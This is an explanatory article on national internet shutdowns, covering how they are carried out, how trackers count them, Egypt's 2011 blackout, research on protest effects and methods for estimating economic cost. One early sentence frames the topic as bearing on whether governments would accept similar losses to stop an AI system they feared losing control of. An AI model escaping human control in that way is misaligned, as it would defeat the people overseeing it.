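# National internet shutdowns and governments' willingness to absorb large economic costs

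## What an internet shutdown is and what it means for a government to accept its cost

An internet shutdown is a disruption of internet access or major online services ordered by an authority, usually a national or state government but sometimes an army, a police force or a court. Shutdowns range from a few hours without mobile data in one district to months in which almost nobody in a country can reach a foreign website. They drew worldwide attention in January 2011, when Egypt's government took most of the country offline during mass protests. They have since become routine, and campaigners documented more than 300 in 2025.

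Shutdowns are also expensive. Card payments fail, deliveries stall and firms that sell online stop selling. *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, an annual report from the privacy-software review site Top10VPN, puts that year's worldwide loss at $19.7 billion. The record since 2011 helps show whether a high enough cost deters governments from shutting down the internet. It also bears on whether governments that feared losing control of an AI system would accept losses on a similar scale to stop it.

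### Kinds of shutdown

Most people who track shutdowns start from the definition used by the #KeepItOn coalition, an alliance of several hundred campaign groups, research centres and media organisations. The definition covers any intentional disruption that makes communications inaccessible "or effectively unusable" for a particular population or place. Marchant and Stremlau (2020) note that advocacy groups led the way in defining shutdowns, and that these groups tend to draw a sharp line between what counts and what does not. In practice, there is no clear boundary between the two.

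A blackout removes all or nearly all internet access in an area. Throttling leaves the connection up but slows it until most services are unusable. Togo's authorities slowed the country's internet every day between 9 a.m. and midnight from 1 July to 5 September 2025, according to *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the annual report of the digital-rights organisation Access Now. Throttling suits a government that wants to deny interfering, because users cannot easily tell it from a bad network. Zhang and Sastry (2025) argue in *Censorship Chokepoints* that people react more mildly to less visible restrictions like this.

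A platform block restricts specific services, such as WhatsApp or X, while the rest of the internet works. Access Now counts a platform block as a shutdown only if people use the service to talk to each other. It classifies blocking a newspaper's website as censorship and does not count it as a shutdown.

A shutdown can be national or regional. The difference affects the cost, because a government can cut off a rebellious province without disrupting the capital, the banks or its own offices.

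### From an order to an outage

Access Now has recorded shutdowns ordered by national executives, state and local governments, courts, police forces and militaries. In India, a state's home department often issues the order, and the law requires officials to publish it. In other countries, the public may never see the order. Rosson and Anthonio found that, outside India, authorities publicly acknowledged only 33% of the shutdowns they imposed during protests and political instability in 2025.

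The order then goes to the operators (mobile companies and internet service providers). Björksten (2022), in *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns*, stresses that these companies do the technical work, so a government's choice of method depends partly on its legal power to compel them. Operators interpret the same order differently, so customers of one company sometimes keep a service that customers of another lose. A government that distrusts a foreign-owned operator can bypass it, for example by having the local power company cut electricity to the cell towers.

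What the operator does next depends on how much the government wants to cut, and where.

The simplest way to shut down the internet in a town or district is to switch off mobile data. An operator can do this tower by tower and leave voice calls and fixed lines working. Where most people go online by phone, this cuts off most users while banks and ministries keep their office broadband.

Operators can cut off a whole country by withdrawing its routes. The internet is made up of separate networks, and each one continually announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver data to, using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). When an operator stops announcing its blocks, routers around the world remove them from their routing tables, and data sent to those addresses can't be delivered. Gabon's network went down this way for 28 hours during a coup attempt in January 2019, when about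 three quarters of the country's address space disappeared from the global routing system. The method is cheap and effective but easy to notice, and both the cut and the later repair take time to spread from router to router. Björksten adds that it works poorly on a small area, because routing protocols automatically search for paths around a gap.

The alternative is to leave the routing announcements in place and discard the traffic. Engineers install a null route, an instruction for the border router to drop any data going to or from a list of addresses. Other networks still receive the announcements and keep sending data, so a monitor that watches only announcements won't detect the shutdown. IODA, a project that detects internet outages, also regularly pings networks in each area, and those pings go unanswered. Iran's recent blackouts used this method. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the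 Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that 80–88% of the country's address blocks were still announced during them.

Blocking specific platforms requires more selective tools than a blackout. Operators can make their address-lookup servers return false answers for a service's name, refuse connections to its addresses, or install equipment that inspects traffic and discards any that matches the service. Users can often get past these measures with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts their traffic and routes it through a server abroad. A VPN doesn't work during a blackout because it needs an internet connection.

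How hard a shutdown is to carry out depends a good deal on the layout of the country's network. In Iran, domestic operators get their foreign connections through a centralised state gateway, so engineers at one company can cut everyone off at nearly the same moment without any action by the operators. Björksten describes Tunisia as also exposed, because a single submarine cable carries all its international traffic. Where dozens of private companies own dozens of cables and border crossings, the government must find, order and supervise each company, and any that refuses or delays leaves a connection open. In Russia, each provider carries out orders to block platforms itself, and the results vary from network to network.

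A national intranet is a domestic network that keeps local services running when foreign connections are cut. It makes a shutdown easier because the government's own offices can stay online. Satellite internet bypasses the gateway, which makes a shutdown harder. Governments and armed forces have responded by targeting satellite services, and Rosson and Anthonio recorded 14 such shutdowns in 2025, up from four in 2024.

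### How many shutdowns there are

Rosson and Anthonio counted 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Top10VPN counted 212 major shutdowns in 28 countries that year. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, counted 916 events in 61 countries over seven years, or about 131 a year, according to Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025*.

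Much of the disagreement comes from what each organisation counts as one shutdown. Access Now tries to count decisions, so it treats a disruption of more than an hour, or a series of them with the same cause and perpetrator, as one shutdown. During the 2025 exam season, Iraq's authorities cut the internet 36 times nationwide and another 16 times in the Kurdistan region alone. Access Now recorded these cuts as six shutdowns, one per exam period. It counted 11 exam shutdowns worldwide that year, while the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) reports 59.

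Trackers differ in how they count platform blocks. Access Now counts a continuing block again each calendar year because it reasons that leaders decide each year to keep it. Top10VPN stops counting a block after 365 days because it assumes that users have moved to other services by then. The Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* includes a block only if it is nationwide and affects one of the country's ten most popular services.

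Access Now and Top10VPN also differ in scope. Access Now includes air strikes on telecoms equipment and shutdowns that one country imposes on another. Top10VPN leaves out shutdowns it considers too narrow to matter economically. It also merges simultaneous local outages in Russia, where one monitoring group estimated more than 600 separate incidents in a single summer.

Which country has the most shutdowns depends on the tracker. For 2025, Access Now ranks Myanmar first with 95 shutdowns, followed by India with 65, and counts 19 in Russia. Top10VPN ranks Russia first with 57. In the Internet Society's seven-year data, India leads by a wide margin with 404 regional shutdowns.

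A high count can also reflect good records. Courts in India have required authorities to publish their shutdown orders, which makes Indian shutdowns easy to find. Access Now believes that Myanmar's military has probably imposed hundreds of local shutdowns that nobody documented. China's count is low partly because its permanent censorship leaves the authorities less need for sudden shutdowns. Changes in documentation could easily produce a rise from 304 to 313, so the yearly totals are better evidence that shutdowns are common than of how fast they are increasing.

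In the Internet Society's review, 70.8% of all recorded events lasted a day or less and 95.4% ended within 30 days. National shutdowns tend to be even shorter, with 83.1% ending within a day and the longest up to the end of 2025 lasting 102 days. Platform blocks either end quickly or last a long time, and those still active have a median age of more than 900 days. Regional shutdowns make up 55.8% of events and 14 of the 20 longest, including one of about 819 days in Ethiopia's Tigray region and one of more than 550 days in Indian-administered Kashmir.

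The circumstances in which governments shut down the internet have also changed. Exam shutdowns rose from 17 in 2019 to 85 in 2024, then fell to 59 in 2025. Protest shutdowns peaked at 49 in 2019, fell sharply, then rose again to 23 in 2024. In Access Now's data, which uses a different unit, armed conflict was by far the most common circumstance in 2025, accounting for 125 of the 313 shutdowns.

Among countries with no earlier internet shutdown on record, 9.5% imposed their first in a year after a bordering country had one in force, compared with about 1% of those without such a neighbour. The Internet Society does not treat this as proof that governments copy their neighbours, because neighbouring countries often share wars, crises and election seasons.

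### A rule for organising the evidence

None of these counts explains why a government goes ahead with a shutdown. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the decision that is a useful start. In it, the censor classifies traffic, estimates the collateral damage of blocking it, and weighs the two to choose an action. The model doesn't specify whose losses count as damage, which matters a great deal for shutdowns.

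A simple rule makes the point explicit. A government shuts down the internet when

(p₀ − p₁) × V > C

p₀ is the chance that the rulers lose power if the internet stays on, and p₁ is the chance if they cut it. V is what holding power is worth to the people deciding, including their income, their safety and perhaps their freedom from prosecution. C is the deciders' cost, the part of the loss that falls on the rulers and the groups that keep them in power. All four values are what the deciders expect at the time.

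Suppose a ruling group values power at $2,000 million and expects a shutdown to lower its chance of losing power from 10% to 8%. The expected gain is 2% of $2,000 million, or $40 million. The table compares that gain with four possible shutdowns. All the numbers are invented.

| Shutdown | National loss ($ million) | Share borne by the deciders | Cost borne by the deciders ($ million) | Go ahead? |
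|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout, with banks and ministries exempt | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | Yes |
| Blackout with no exemptions | 1,200 | 10% | 120 | No |
| Long blackout of a region where the rulers own little | 5,000 | 0.5% | 25 | Yes |
| Brief cut in the capital's business district | 100 | 50% | 50 | No |

The decision-makers in the table go ahead with the most damaging shutdown but not the least damaging one. If they bore the full $1,000 million cost of the blackout in the top row, it would be worthwhile to them only if they expected it to reduce their chance of losing power by more than 50 percentage points. If they bear 3% of the cost, a reduction of more than 1.5 points is enough.

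The decision depends as much on the threat to the group's power as on its share of the cost, so a cost that deters a government in a quiet year may not deter it during a revolt. If the protests grow until the group sees a 40% chance of losing power, and a shutdown would cut that to 25%, the expected gain rises to $300 million. Even the blackout with no exemptions then becomes worthwhile for the group.

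An observer therefore learns little from a shutdown about how much national loss a government will tolerate. The $1,000 million blackout and the $5,000 million one look like the same kind of choice from outside, and in both the rulers expected to lose $30 million or less themselves. At most, the observer can infer that the rulers expected to gain more than they expected to lose.

They may also have been wrong. A group that plans a three-day blackout costing it $10 million a day expects to lose $30 million. If the blackout lasts two weeks, the group loses $140 million, a total it never agreed to. Each morning it weighs losing another $10 million against the risk of switching the network back on, without counting the money already lost. A government can therefore bear the full cost of a long shutdown without ever having decided to accept it.

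With the right guesses for V and p₀, the rule will fit any shutdown after the fact, so it explains nothing by itself. It is useful only with separate evidence for each term, such as who signed the order, what they feared, whose connections stayed on and whose business failed. The Internet Society attributes the length of regional shutdowns to their more limited economic and reputational damage, which fits the rule well. But nearly all the longest regional cases come from wars or severe political instability, where the threat also lasts longer, so the durations alone cannot show whether limited damage or a lasting threat explains them. Exam shutdowns fit the rule less easily, since cheating in a school exam does not bring down a government. The officials who order them more likely fear embarrassment over leaked papers, and the shutdown inconveniences them for a few hours.

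No tracker can count the cases in which a government considered a shutdown, looked at the likely cost and left the network on. If cost does deter governments, most of the shutdowns it prevented will be missing from the data.

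## Egypt in 2011 and the belief that shutdowns defeat themselves

On 1 February 2005 King Gyanendra of Nepal dismissed his government, declared a state of emergency and cut the country's telephone lines and internet connections. He said he needed direct rule to defeat a Maoist insurgency. The blackout made it harder for the parties he had removed from office to call their supporters onto the streets. Internet access returned after about a week, and the king kept direct rule until mass protests forced him to give it up in April 2006.

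Nepal's blackout is often described as the first national one. *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo, 2020) traces the first known case in Africa to Guinea in February 2007, when President Lansana Conté responded to a surge of protests by ordering all four of the country's internet providers to suspend service.

China went much further, though only in one region. On 5 July 2009 ethnic riots broke out in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang in the far west, and killed nearly 200 people by the official count. The authorities accused Uyghur exiles of using the internet to stir up the violence, and they cut the whole region off from the internet and blocked text messages and international calls. They did not restore full access until May 2010, roughly ten months later. The riots never threatened the Communist Party's hold on the country, and the shutdown did little harm to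 the coastal provinces, where most of China's exporters are.

Cuts on this scale were rare. *The Dictators' Digital Dilemma* (Howard, Agarwal and Hussain, 2011) counted 606 occasions since 1995 on which governments had interfered with digital networks, but most of these involved particular websites or users. A slightly smaller version of the dataset, in *When Do States Disconnect Their Digital Networks*, has 566 incidents, of which 49 were complete network shutdowns. Even those 49 seem to include blocks of a single large service such as YouTube.

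### Five days in Egypt

Protests against President Hosni Mubarak, who had ruled Egypt for 30 years, began on 25 January 2011, eleven days after a revolt drove out Tunisia's president. Between 20,000 and 50,000 people reached Tahrir Square in central Cairo. The government blocked Facebook and Twitter for several hours that day, then restored them in the evening after activists found ways around the block. The organisers called a second, larger day of protest for Friday 28 January.

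Just after midnight on the 28th, Egypt's main internet providers went offline within minutes of each other. Gerbaudo (2013), in *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'*, explains that the state owned the cables carrying most of the country's traffic and could exploit a few bottlenecks in the network. By morning the mobile phone companies had also shut down in most areas. The government spared one provider, Noor Data Networks, which served the stock exchange.

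The blackout was incomplete, and some activists stayed in contact with the outside world through satellite phones and dial-up connections to Israel and Europe. Accounts of the timing also differ. Howard and colleagues write that engineers at one large provider did not act on the order until Saturday, and that other providers were back online by Monday.

More than 200,000 people gathered in central Cairo on 28 January. Crowds burned the ruling party's headquarters and dozens of police stations, and by 6 p.m. they had overwhelmed the police, so the government called in the army. Phone service came back the next day, according to MERIP's *Revolution and Counter-Revolution in the Egyptian Media* (2011), but the internet and text messaging stayed off for five days. Mubarak resigned on 11 February, nine days after the internet returned. A court later fined him and other members of his government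 tens of millions of dollars for ordering the shutdown, a penalty they faced only because they had lost power. The OECD estimated that the shutdown had cost the economy about $90 million.

### The dictator's dilemma

Egypt seemed to confirm a well-known argument. In 1985 George Shultz, then the US secretary of state, had argued that closed societies could either stifle information technology and fall behind economically, or admit it and see their control erode. People writing about the internet later called this the dictator's dilemma. Global Policy's *Political and Economic Tradeoffs* traces the digital version to the late 2000s and describes models in which a ruler picks the level of restriction that best balances economic harm against loss of control.

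According to this argument, a modern economy depends on the network, but opponents can use the same network to find each other, spread news of abuses and organise protests. A government cannot block the opposition's use without losing the economic use, so a ruler who cuts the connection to stop the opposition also damages the economy that keeps the regime solvent.

Howard and colleagues concluded from this in 2011 that authoritarian governments could not block access for extended periods, because of the economic damage and pressure from abroad. Xinjiang's ten-month shutdown was already evidence against this claim, and the shutdowns of more than 500 days in Tigray and Kashmir have since refuted it for regional shutdowns.

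The argument is weakest at its third step. Egypt kept the stock exchange's provider online. When Syria's government cut the internet in 2011, it left its own networks and those of important industries running, according to SyriaUntold's *Keeping Syria connected during war*. A government that can separate useful traffic from dangerous traffic, even crudely, can avoid much of the dilemma. A government can also cut everything for a week and then reconnect, losing a week of business but keeping the country's long-term access. The dilemma applies fully only to a permanent, complete cut, which hardly any government has chosen.

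After Egypt, people added to this older claim about growth by arguing that a shutdown also brings more people onto the streets. The order of events seemed to support this. Mubarak cut the network, the crowds multiplied, and the police lost control of the streets the same day. He left office two weeks later. CBS News reported on a paper arguing that regimes that shut down information sources bring about their own downfall.

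We can't tell whether the blackout hurt Mubarak just because he fell soon after it. Governments usually turn to blackouts when they are already in trouble, so many will fall afterwards whatever effect the blackout has. Suppose 100 governments each face a revolt with a 40% chance of toppling them, and all of them cut the internet, which lowers the chance to 30%. About 30 will still fall soon after a shutdown, and each will look like a case of backfire, even though the shutdowns saved about ten others.

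### Did the blackout enlarge Egypt's protests?

The paper behind the headlines was by Navid Hassanpour, then a graduate student at Yale. The later book version, *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* (Hassanpour, 2017), compares 25 January with 28 January minute by minute, using dozens of emails that organisers sent before the first protest. He argues that the shutdown spread the protests out. They had centred on Tahrir Square, but on the 28th they broke out across Cairo, in too many places for the police to contain.

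Slee (2011), a blogger who reviewed the original paper, explains its theory. In this theory, each person joins a protest once the share of their contacts who are protesting passes a personal threshold. A few people have a threshold of zero and protest first. In a dense network, most people have many inactive contacts, who keep that share low. Cutting the network removes the distant ones, which can raise the share enough for more people to join.

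An invented example shows how this could work. A woman will join a protest if at least 40% of her contacts are protesting. Her seven online friends are all at home, but two of her three neighbours are marching. That makes two protesters out of ten, or 20%, so she stays in. When the internet goes off, she hears only from her neighbours, 67% of whom are marching, so she goes out. A shutdown could also have the opposite effect. A man with the same threshold has three neighbours, all at home, and seven online friends, five of whom are marching. Half his contacts are protesting, so he joins when the internet is on, but when it is off he hears only from his neighbours and stays home.

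The theory therefore predicts that a blackout will change who protests and where, but it doesn't predict more protesters in total without further facts about who knows whom. Slee reads the paper in much the same way, as more about the shape of protest than its size.

Hassanpour's evidence is that the single large gathering at Tahrir gave way to eight separate protests around Cairo. He suggests that the shutdown angered people who had taken no interest in politics and forced others to meet face to face. Slee found this possible but was not convinced.

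The protests would probably have grown and spread to some degree even with the internet on. The first protest had far exceeded expectations, which persuaded many hesitant people and political groups to join the next one. The organisers had also planned marches from mosques across Cairo after Friday prayers.

Gerbaudo interviewed 15 middle-class activists, mostly in Cairo in the summer of 2011, who described two effects of the blackout. It made the government look reckless to young people who saw their phones and internet access as part of their personal freedom. It also meant that sympathisers who had been following events from home had to go out to learn what was happening or find their friends. These accounts are good evidence that the blackout pushed some people into the streets, but they can't show how many it kept at home, because the sample didn't include people who stayed away.

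The blackout's effect also depended on how much the protesters relied on the internet. Wilson and Dunn, in *Digital Media in the Egyptian Revolution*, found that social media use was not dominant in the demonstrations, though it may have helped to connect and motivate people. By 28 January, many people already knew the date and the meeting points. The blackout clearly failed to stop the protest, but the evidence that it made the protest bigger is much weaker.

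### Protest under later shutdowns

Rydzak and colleagues later studied African countries that disrupted the internet or social media between January 2017 and early May 2019. They compared daily counts of demonstrations and riots before, during and after each shutdown, using data from ACLED, a database of political conflict. Where protest was already under way, it usually continued at about the same level or rose. In Algeria, both the protests of 2017 and the 2019 movement that removed President Abdelaziz Bouteflika reached some of their highest frequencies during a shutdown.

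Their longest example is Sudan. In December 2018, a few days into protests over rising prices, the authorities blocked social media for 68 days. Facebook's share of social media page views in the country fell from an average of about 56% to less than 10%. The protests continued, partly because the Sudanese Professionals Association, an alliance of 17 unions, could organise through its members. The army removed President Omar al-Bashir in April 2019, about six weeks after the block ended.

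Rydzak and colleagues say that they did not set out to establish statistical links. They chose cases in which people were already protesting and left out shutdowns that governments imposed before elections, so their comparison would miss any shutdown that stopped a protest before it began.

Belenkov and Sedashov (2025), in *A cork or a faucet*, used data on Indian districts from 2016 to 2022 to test whether a shutdown on one day predicted the number of protest events in the same district the next day. They found that it predicted more of them, much as Rydzak had earlier found for riots in India. But officials may cut the internet when they expect trouble the next day, which would produce the same pattern even if the shutdown had no effect. Belenkov and Sedashov raise a separate concern, which is that they had no attendance figures and so could not rule out that shutdowns split large marches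 into several small ones and reduced the total number of people. That would fit Hassanpour's claim about dispersal while also giving the government some of what it wanted.

The best evidence that a shutdown can suppress protest comes from Myanmar. Fertig's *Technology of liberation or control* studies the weeks after the military coup of February 2021. About six weeks in, the army ordered operators to block all mobile data nationwide. Fertig mapped mobile signal strength to estimate how many people in each township had reliable access, then combined the map with ACLED's records and more than 17 million Facebook posts. Fertig expected the shutdown to change behaviour most where the most people had been online.

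Daily Facebook posts fell by more than half and protests by about 25%. For every additional 10,000 connected people in a township, protests fell by a further 8–9%. Fertig found no such effect on armed clashes or attacks on civilians. Later shutdowns still reduced Facebook activity but no longer had a significant effect on protests. He argues that by then opponents had largely stopped using Facebook for politics because the army was watching it and arresting people for their posts.

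This design is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, but in the same days soldiers killed dozens of protesters in Yangon and the army put parts of the city under martial law. If this crackdown was heaviest in well-connected townships, the estimated effect of the shutdown would include some of the effect of the crackdown.

Bangladesh's government cut the internet in July 2024 during student protests, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country on 5 August, a sequence similar to Egypt's. But *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) dates the sharpest change in protesters' behaviour to the first wave of killings around 16 July, before the nationwide blackout. Its main variables, local repression and the shock of those deaths, account for about 19% of the day-to-day variation in protest, so other causes could also have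 mattered. A qualitative study of the same events, *Internet blackouts and digital authoritarianism* (2025), found that the blackout temporarily stalled coordination and masked repression before the movement re-formed.

Together, these studies do not show that shutdowns generally defeat themselves or that they reliably work. A shutdown seems most likely to reduce protest when people depend on the internet to organise and have had little time to build alternatives. It does less against a movement backed by unions, mosques or neighbourhood groups.

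### Shutdowns as a military tool

A government at war may shut down the internet for reasons other than reducing crowds. The political scientist Anita Gohdes studied Syria, where rebels used phones and the internet to coordinate attacks and locate targets. She compared documented daily killings by the government with records of nationwide outages between March 2011 and September 2013. In Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research, she reported significantly more state killings around the blackouts, especially in regions where government and opposition forces were fighting directly. The increase began just before the connection went down.

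Gohdes concluded that the blackouts were more likely part of military offensives, meant to stop rebels from coordinating their response, than an attempt to hide massacres. She estimated how many deaths went unrecorded on days with and without internet access, and found no systematic difference. Her later work on Syria, summarised in Hertie School's *The connection between internet accessibility and state violence*, found that government violence was more targeted where people had internet access and more indiscriminate where they did not. A government that cuts the network loses some of its ability to find particular opponents through surveillance.

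The timing supports Gohdes's account of why the Syrian government cut the internet. It doesn't show that the offensives succeeded because of the blackouts, since the army might have killed as many people and taken as much ground without them.

Whether a shutdown works also depends on the aim it is judged by. Officials usually say they want to prevent violence, terrorism or false rumours. Myanmar's 2021 blackout reduced peaceful protest but not violence, so it would fail by that standard. GNET's *Manipulating Access to Communication Technology* (2022) noted that little empirical work existed on whether shutdowns achieve the aims governments claim for them.

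In September 2026 the telecoms company Vodafone published a collection of expert assessments. *Network Shutdowns in a Connected World* concludes that shutdowns often fail to achieve their stated aims and that governments frequently overstate the security case for them. A shutdown can slow emergency calls and weaken the monitoring of cyberattacks, and it makes rumours harder to correct. Vodafone has an interest in this conclusion, since operators lose money and customers' trust during shutdowns, and it was one of the companies that carried out Mubarak's order in 2011. The conclusion also concerns public safety and national security, so it might not much trouble a ruler who mainly wanted to get through an election.

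### Whose losses a ruler has to count

Selectorate theory gives one reason a ruler might accept a shutdown that badly damages the country. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy the coalition may be close to half the voters, while in a dictatorship it may be a few hundred generals, officials and business owners.

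Leaders keep their coalition loyal with private rewards, such as cash, posts and contracts, or with public goods that benefit everybody, such as safety and economic growth. The size of the coalition determines which is cheaper. A leader can give 1,000 people $100,000 each with $100 million, but the same sum split among a million people gives each only $100, and the leader would do better to spend it on roads or schools. A small coalition drawn from a large selectorate is also easier to keep loyal, because a member who defects to a challenger has little chance of a place in the next coalition.

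The theory predicts that leaders with small coalitions will give less weight to shutdown losses that fall outside their coalition. In the earlier example of a $1,000 million blackout, the leader could fully compensate the coalition for its $30 million share, perhaps with a few contracts or tax exemptions. The leader would still bear some of the remaining loss, because failing businesses pay less tax and taxes help fund the coalition's rewards. This would affect a leader who relies on oil revenue less.

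Authoritarian governments ordered 30 of the 49 complete shutdowns in Howard and colleagues' dataset, and democracies ordered 13. Rydzak and colleagues cite a count in which every African country that disrupted its networks between 2014 and early 2019 was an authoritarian or hybrid regime. By June 2019, 26 countries in those two categories had disrupted their networks and 17 had not.

But small coalitions tend to come with weak courts and state-owned telecoms companies, and either could explain the pattern just as well. Freyburg and Garbe (2018), in *Blocking the Bottleneck*, examined ownership directly. For 33 national elections in sub-Saharan Africa between 2014 and 2016, ten of which had a shutdown, they recorded whether the state held a majority stake in at least one internet provider, whether the country was an autocracy, and whether people outside the government committed election violence.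 They then looked for combinations of these conditions that always or never coincided with a shutdown.

| Combination | Elections | Shutdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy, state-majority provider | 6 | Yes |
| No state-majority provider, election violence | 4 | Yes |
| Democracy, state-majority provider | 14 | No |
| No state-majority provider, no election violence | 9 | No |

Majority state ownership alone doesn't lead to shutdowns, since 14 elections in democracies with a state-majority provider passed without one. It isn't necessary for them either. In Uganda in 2016, the state had no majority stake in any provider, yet the major companies blocked social media when the government told them to, though Vodafone's Ugandan service stayed up. These findings are tentative because there were so few elections that coding one or two differently could break the pattern, and Freyburg and Garbe had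 doubts about whether the disruptions in Ethiopia and Equatorial Guinea were tied to the elections at all. Still, the results suggest that governments need both a motive and a means of making operators obey.

None of these studies measured how much of the loss fell on the ruler's own supporters, which is the loss that matters most in selectorate theory. In 2011 that share may have been large. Howard and colleagues point out that in most of the countries they studied, only a small part of the population was online, mostly wealthy, educated and urban people. Authoritarian governments most need to keep the support of these people, because regimes are most likely to fail when their elites defect. In Egypt the shutdown hit the middle class hardest and also crippled government agencies.

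Since then, cheap smartphones have brought many poorer people online, which probably spreads the loss more widely. Governments also increasingly cut only mobile data. Rydzak and colleagues observe that in Africa this affects likely protesters while sparing much of the economy. If the theory is right, such changes make shutdowns easier for a ruler to accept even as the national loss grows.

### What rulers believe

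A ruler decides whether to order a shutdown based on its expected effects, which may differ from its actual ones. There is little direct evidence about those expectations. Rydzak and colleagues report that most published or leaked shutdown orders convey an expectation that the shutdown will weaken dissent. Officials write such orders partly to justify themselves, so the orders are an imperfect guide to what officials privately believe. Mubarak's government seems not to have expected its shutdown to draw out larger crowds, according to Howard and colleagues.

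Egypt's example did not deter other governments. Of Africa's 14 longest-ruling heads of state in early 2019, 11 had ordered a shutdown. Garbe (2023) reports that disruptions accompanied a third of all national elections in sub-Saharan Africa between 2015 and 2020. Rulers may order shutdowns without being confident that they work, because even a small chance of success is reason enough to try one that does them little harm.

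A president who cuts off the internet and stays in power can't know whether he would have stayed in power anyway. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, kept power after his government turned off the internet every night for about a month following the 2016 election. Access Now notes that Uganda's president is now in his seventh term, despite reports of election fraud. Other leaders can conclude from such cases that shutdowns work. They can also attribute Mubarak's fall to his loss of the army's support, and they may be right.

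Shutdowns may provoke less public anger than the Egyptian activists' accounts suggest. Strauch combined records of internet outages with Afrobarometer, a survey of African public opinion, and compared the views of people interviewed before and after an outage in their area. She had expected citizens to blame the government and rate their leaders lower, but they did not. The sample included 953 people interviewed within ten days of losing service. Since governments rarely admit to ordering a shutdown, some respondents may have blamed the phone company.

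In 2022 the Carnegie Endowment predicted that full blackouts would become less common as governments got better at blocking individual sites and services. That shift would have made sense for rulers who had concluded that blackouts were too expensive or too likely to backfire. Hours of single-platform blocks did rise by 66% from 2024 to 2025, according to Vodafone's figures, but hours of full blackout also rose, by 47%.

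## How the economic cost of a shutdown is estimated

Campaigners have tried to dissuade governments from shutdowns by estimating what they cost. Alp Toker, founder of the internet monitoring group NetBlocks, told Index on Censorship that appeals to free speech don't always have the impact they should, "but financial figures make authorities listen". A contributor to a Kenyan internet policy mailing list similarly argued, in KICTANet's *The Economic Cost of Internet Shutdowns*, that governments understand money better than human rights.

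Estimates of a shutdown's daily cost vary enormously, ranging for one country from a few million dollars to several billion. Most come from multiplying the size of the economy by the share assumed to stop when the internet goes off, and then by the number of days, rather than from measuring actual losses.

### Early estimates from telecoms revenue and data use

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, estimated that Egypt's five-day shutdown cost $90 million, based on telecoms and internet companies losing about $18 million a day in revenue. Over a full year, losses at that rate would have equalled 3–4% of GDP, so five days came to about 0.05% of annual GDP. Werthein (2011) reproduced the OECD's statement in a blog post, *The economic impact of shutting down Internet and mobile phone services in Egypt*.

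The OECD called this estimate a minimum because it left out tourism, online shopping and call centres. Egypt's outsourcing firms alone earned about $3 million per working day from customers abroad. The OECD also warned that Egypt would find it much harder to convince foreign companies that its networks were reliable (Associated Press, *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says*, 2011). It did not estimate that damage, and thought it might be extremely difficult to separate the shutdown's long-term effects from those of the political upheaval.

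Five years later Facebook, whose services governments often block, commissioned a more general estimate. Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016) starts from research on 14 countries, where doubling mobile data use was associated with an average of 0.5 percentage points more growth in GDP per person. Deloitte assumed that losing all mobile data for a year would reduce growth by the same amount. It divided that loss by 365 to get the loss for one day, then scaled the result up to include fixed lines.

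For a country of 10 million people with a GDP of $100 billion, half a percent of GDP is $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, before the addition for fixed lines. Deloitte's average estimates of the daily loss per 10 million people are $23.6 million in highly connected countries, $6.6 million in countries with medium connectivity and $0.6 million in poorly connected ones. At the average incomes Deloitte gives for each group, these losses are about 2%, 1.5% and 0.4% of a day's GDP.

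Deloitte warned that its figures might be an upper bound for very short shutdowns, because the research behind them covered longer periods. But two other methods in its appendix give higher figures. For poorly connected countries, these are $2.2 million and $10.5 million, compared with its main estimate of $0.6 million. Deloitte preferred the lowest figures because it considered them best suited to temporary shutdowns, and it did not test any of the three methods against losses from a real shutdown.

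People who repeat such figures also tend to drop the units. A policy brief by the Internet Society (2017) stated that even countries with low levels of internet access stood to lose $6.6 million a day. That was Deloitte's figure per 10 million people in a country with medium connectivity. A poorly connected country of 50 million would lose $3 million a day by Deloitte's method.

### Formulas based on the digital economy

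Most later figures descend from a formula that Darrell West published at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, calculated the cost of a national shutdown roughly as follows:

Cost = GDP × (days ÷ 365) × digital economy's share of GDP × (1 + 1.54)

For a regional shutdown, West also multiplied the estimate by the region's share of the population, and for a mobile-only shutdown, by the share of people with mobile subscriptions. For blocks of apps such as WhatsApp, he replaced the digital economy's share of GDP with 0.23%, a figure from research on what free online services added to the US economy in 2013.

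The 1.54 is a multiplier for damage to other businesses. West took it from a 2009 study which estimated that each internet job supports about 1.54 jobs elsewhere. In his example of a one-week outage in the United States, a GDP of $18.4 trillion, a digital share of 6% and a duration of 1.9% of a year give a direct loss of about $21 billion. West's estimate is $54.1 billion, so about 60% of it comes from the multiplier. But a ratio of jobs in normal times is weak evidence of how much a temporary shutdown hurts other businesses. For example, a café near a software company may depend on its staff for customers, but most of them still eat lunch during an outage.

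West found 81 shutdowns in 19 countries between July 2015 and June 2016 and estimated their total cost at $2.4 billion. He called this estimate conservative because it excluded lost taxes and damage to investors' confidence. The largest component, $1.04 billion, came from national blocks of apps and services. This component, more than 40% of the first worldwide total, depended on applying one estimate about American internet users to countries such as Morocco and Saudi Arabia.

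CIPESA, a Uganda-based internet policy organisation, developed the next method specifically for Africa. It thought that losses continued after the connection returned because shutdowns disrupt supply chains. Quartz's *Internet shutdowns are increasingly taking a toll on Africa's economies* reports that CIPESA's framework also covers worker productivity, investor confidence and foreign investment. CIPESA's *Report Launch* (2017) puts the total cost of shutdowns in ten countries since 2015 at "up to" $237 million, but Quartz reported it as at least $235 million.

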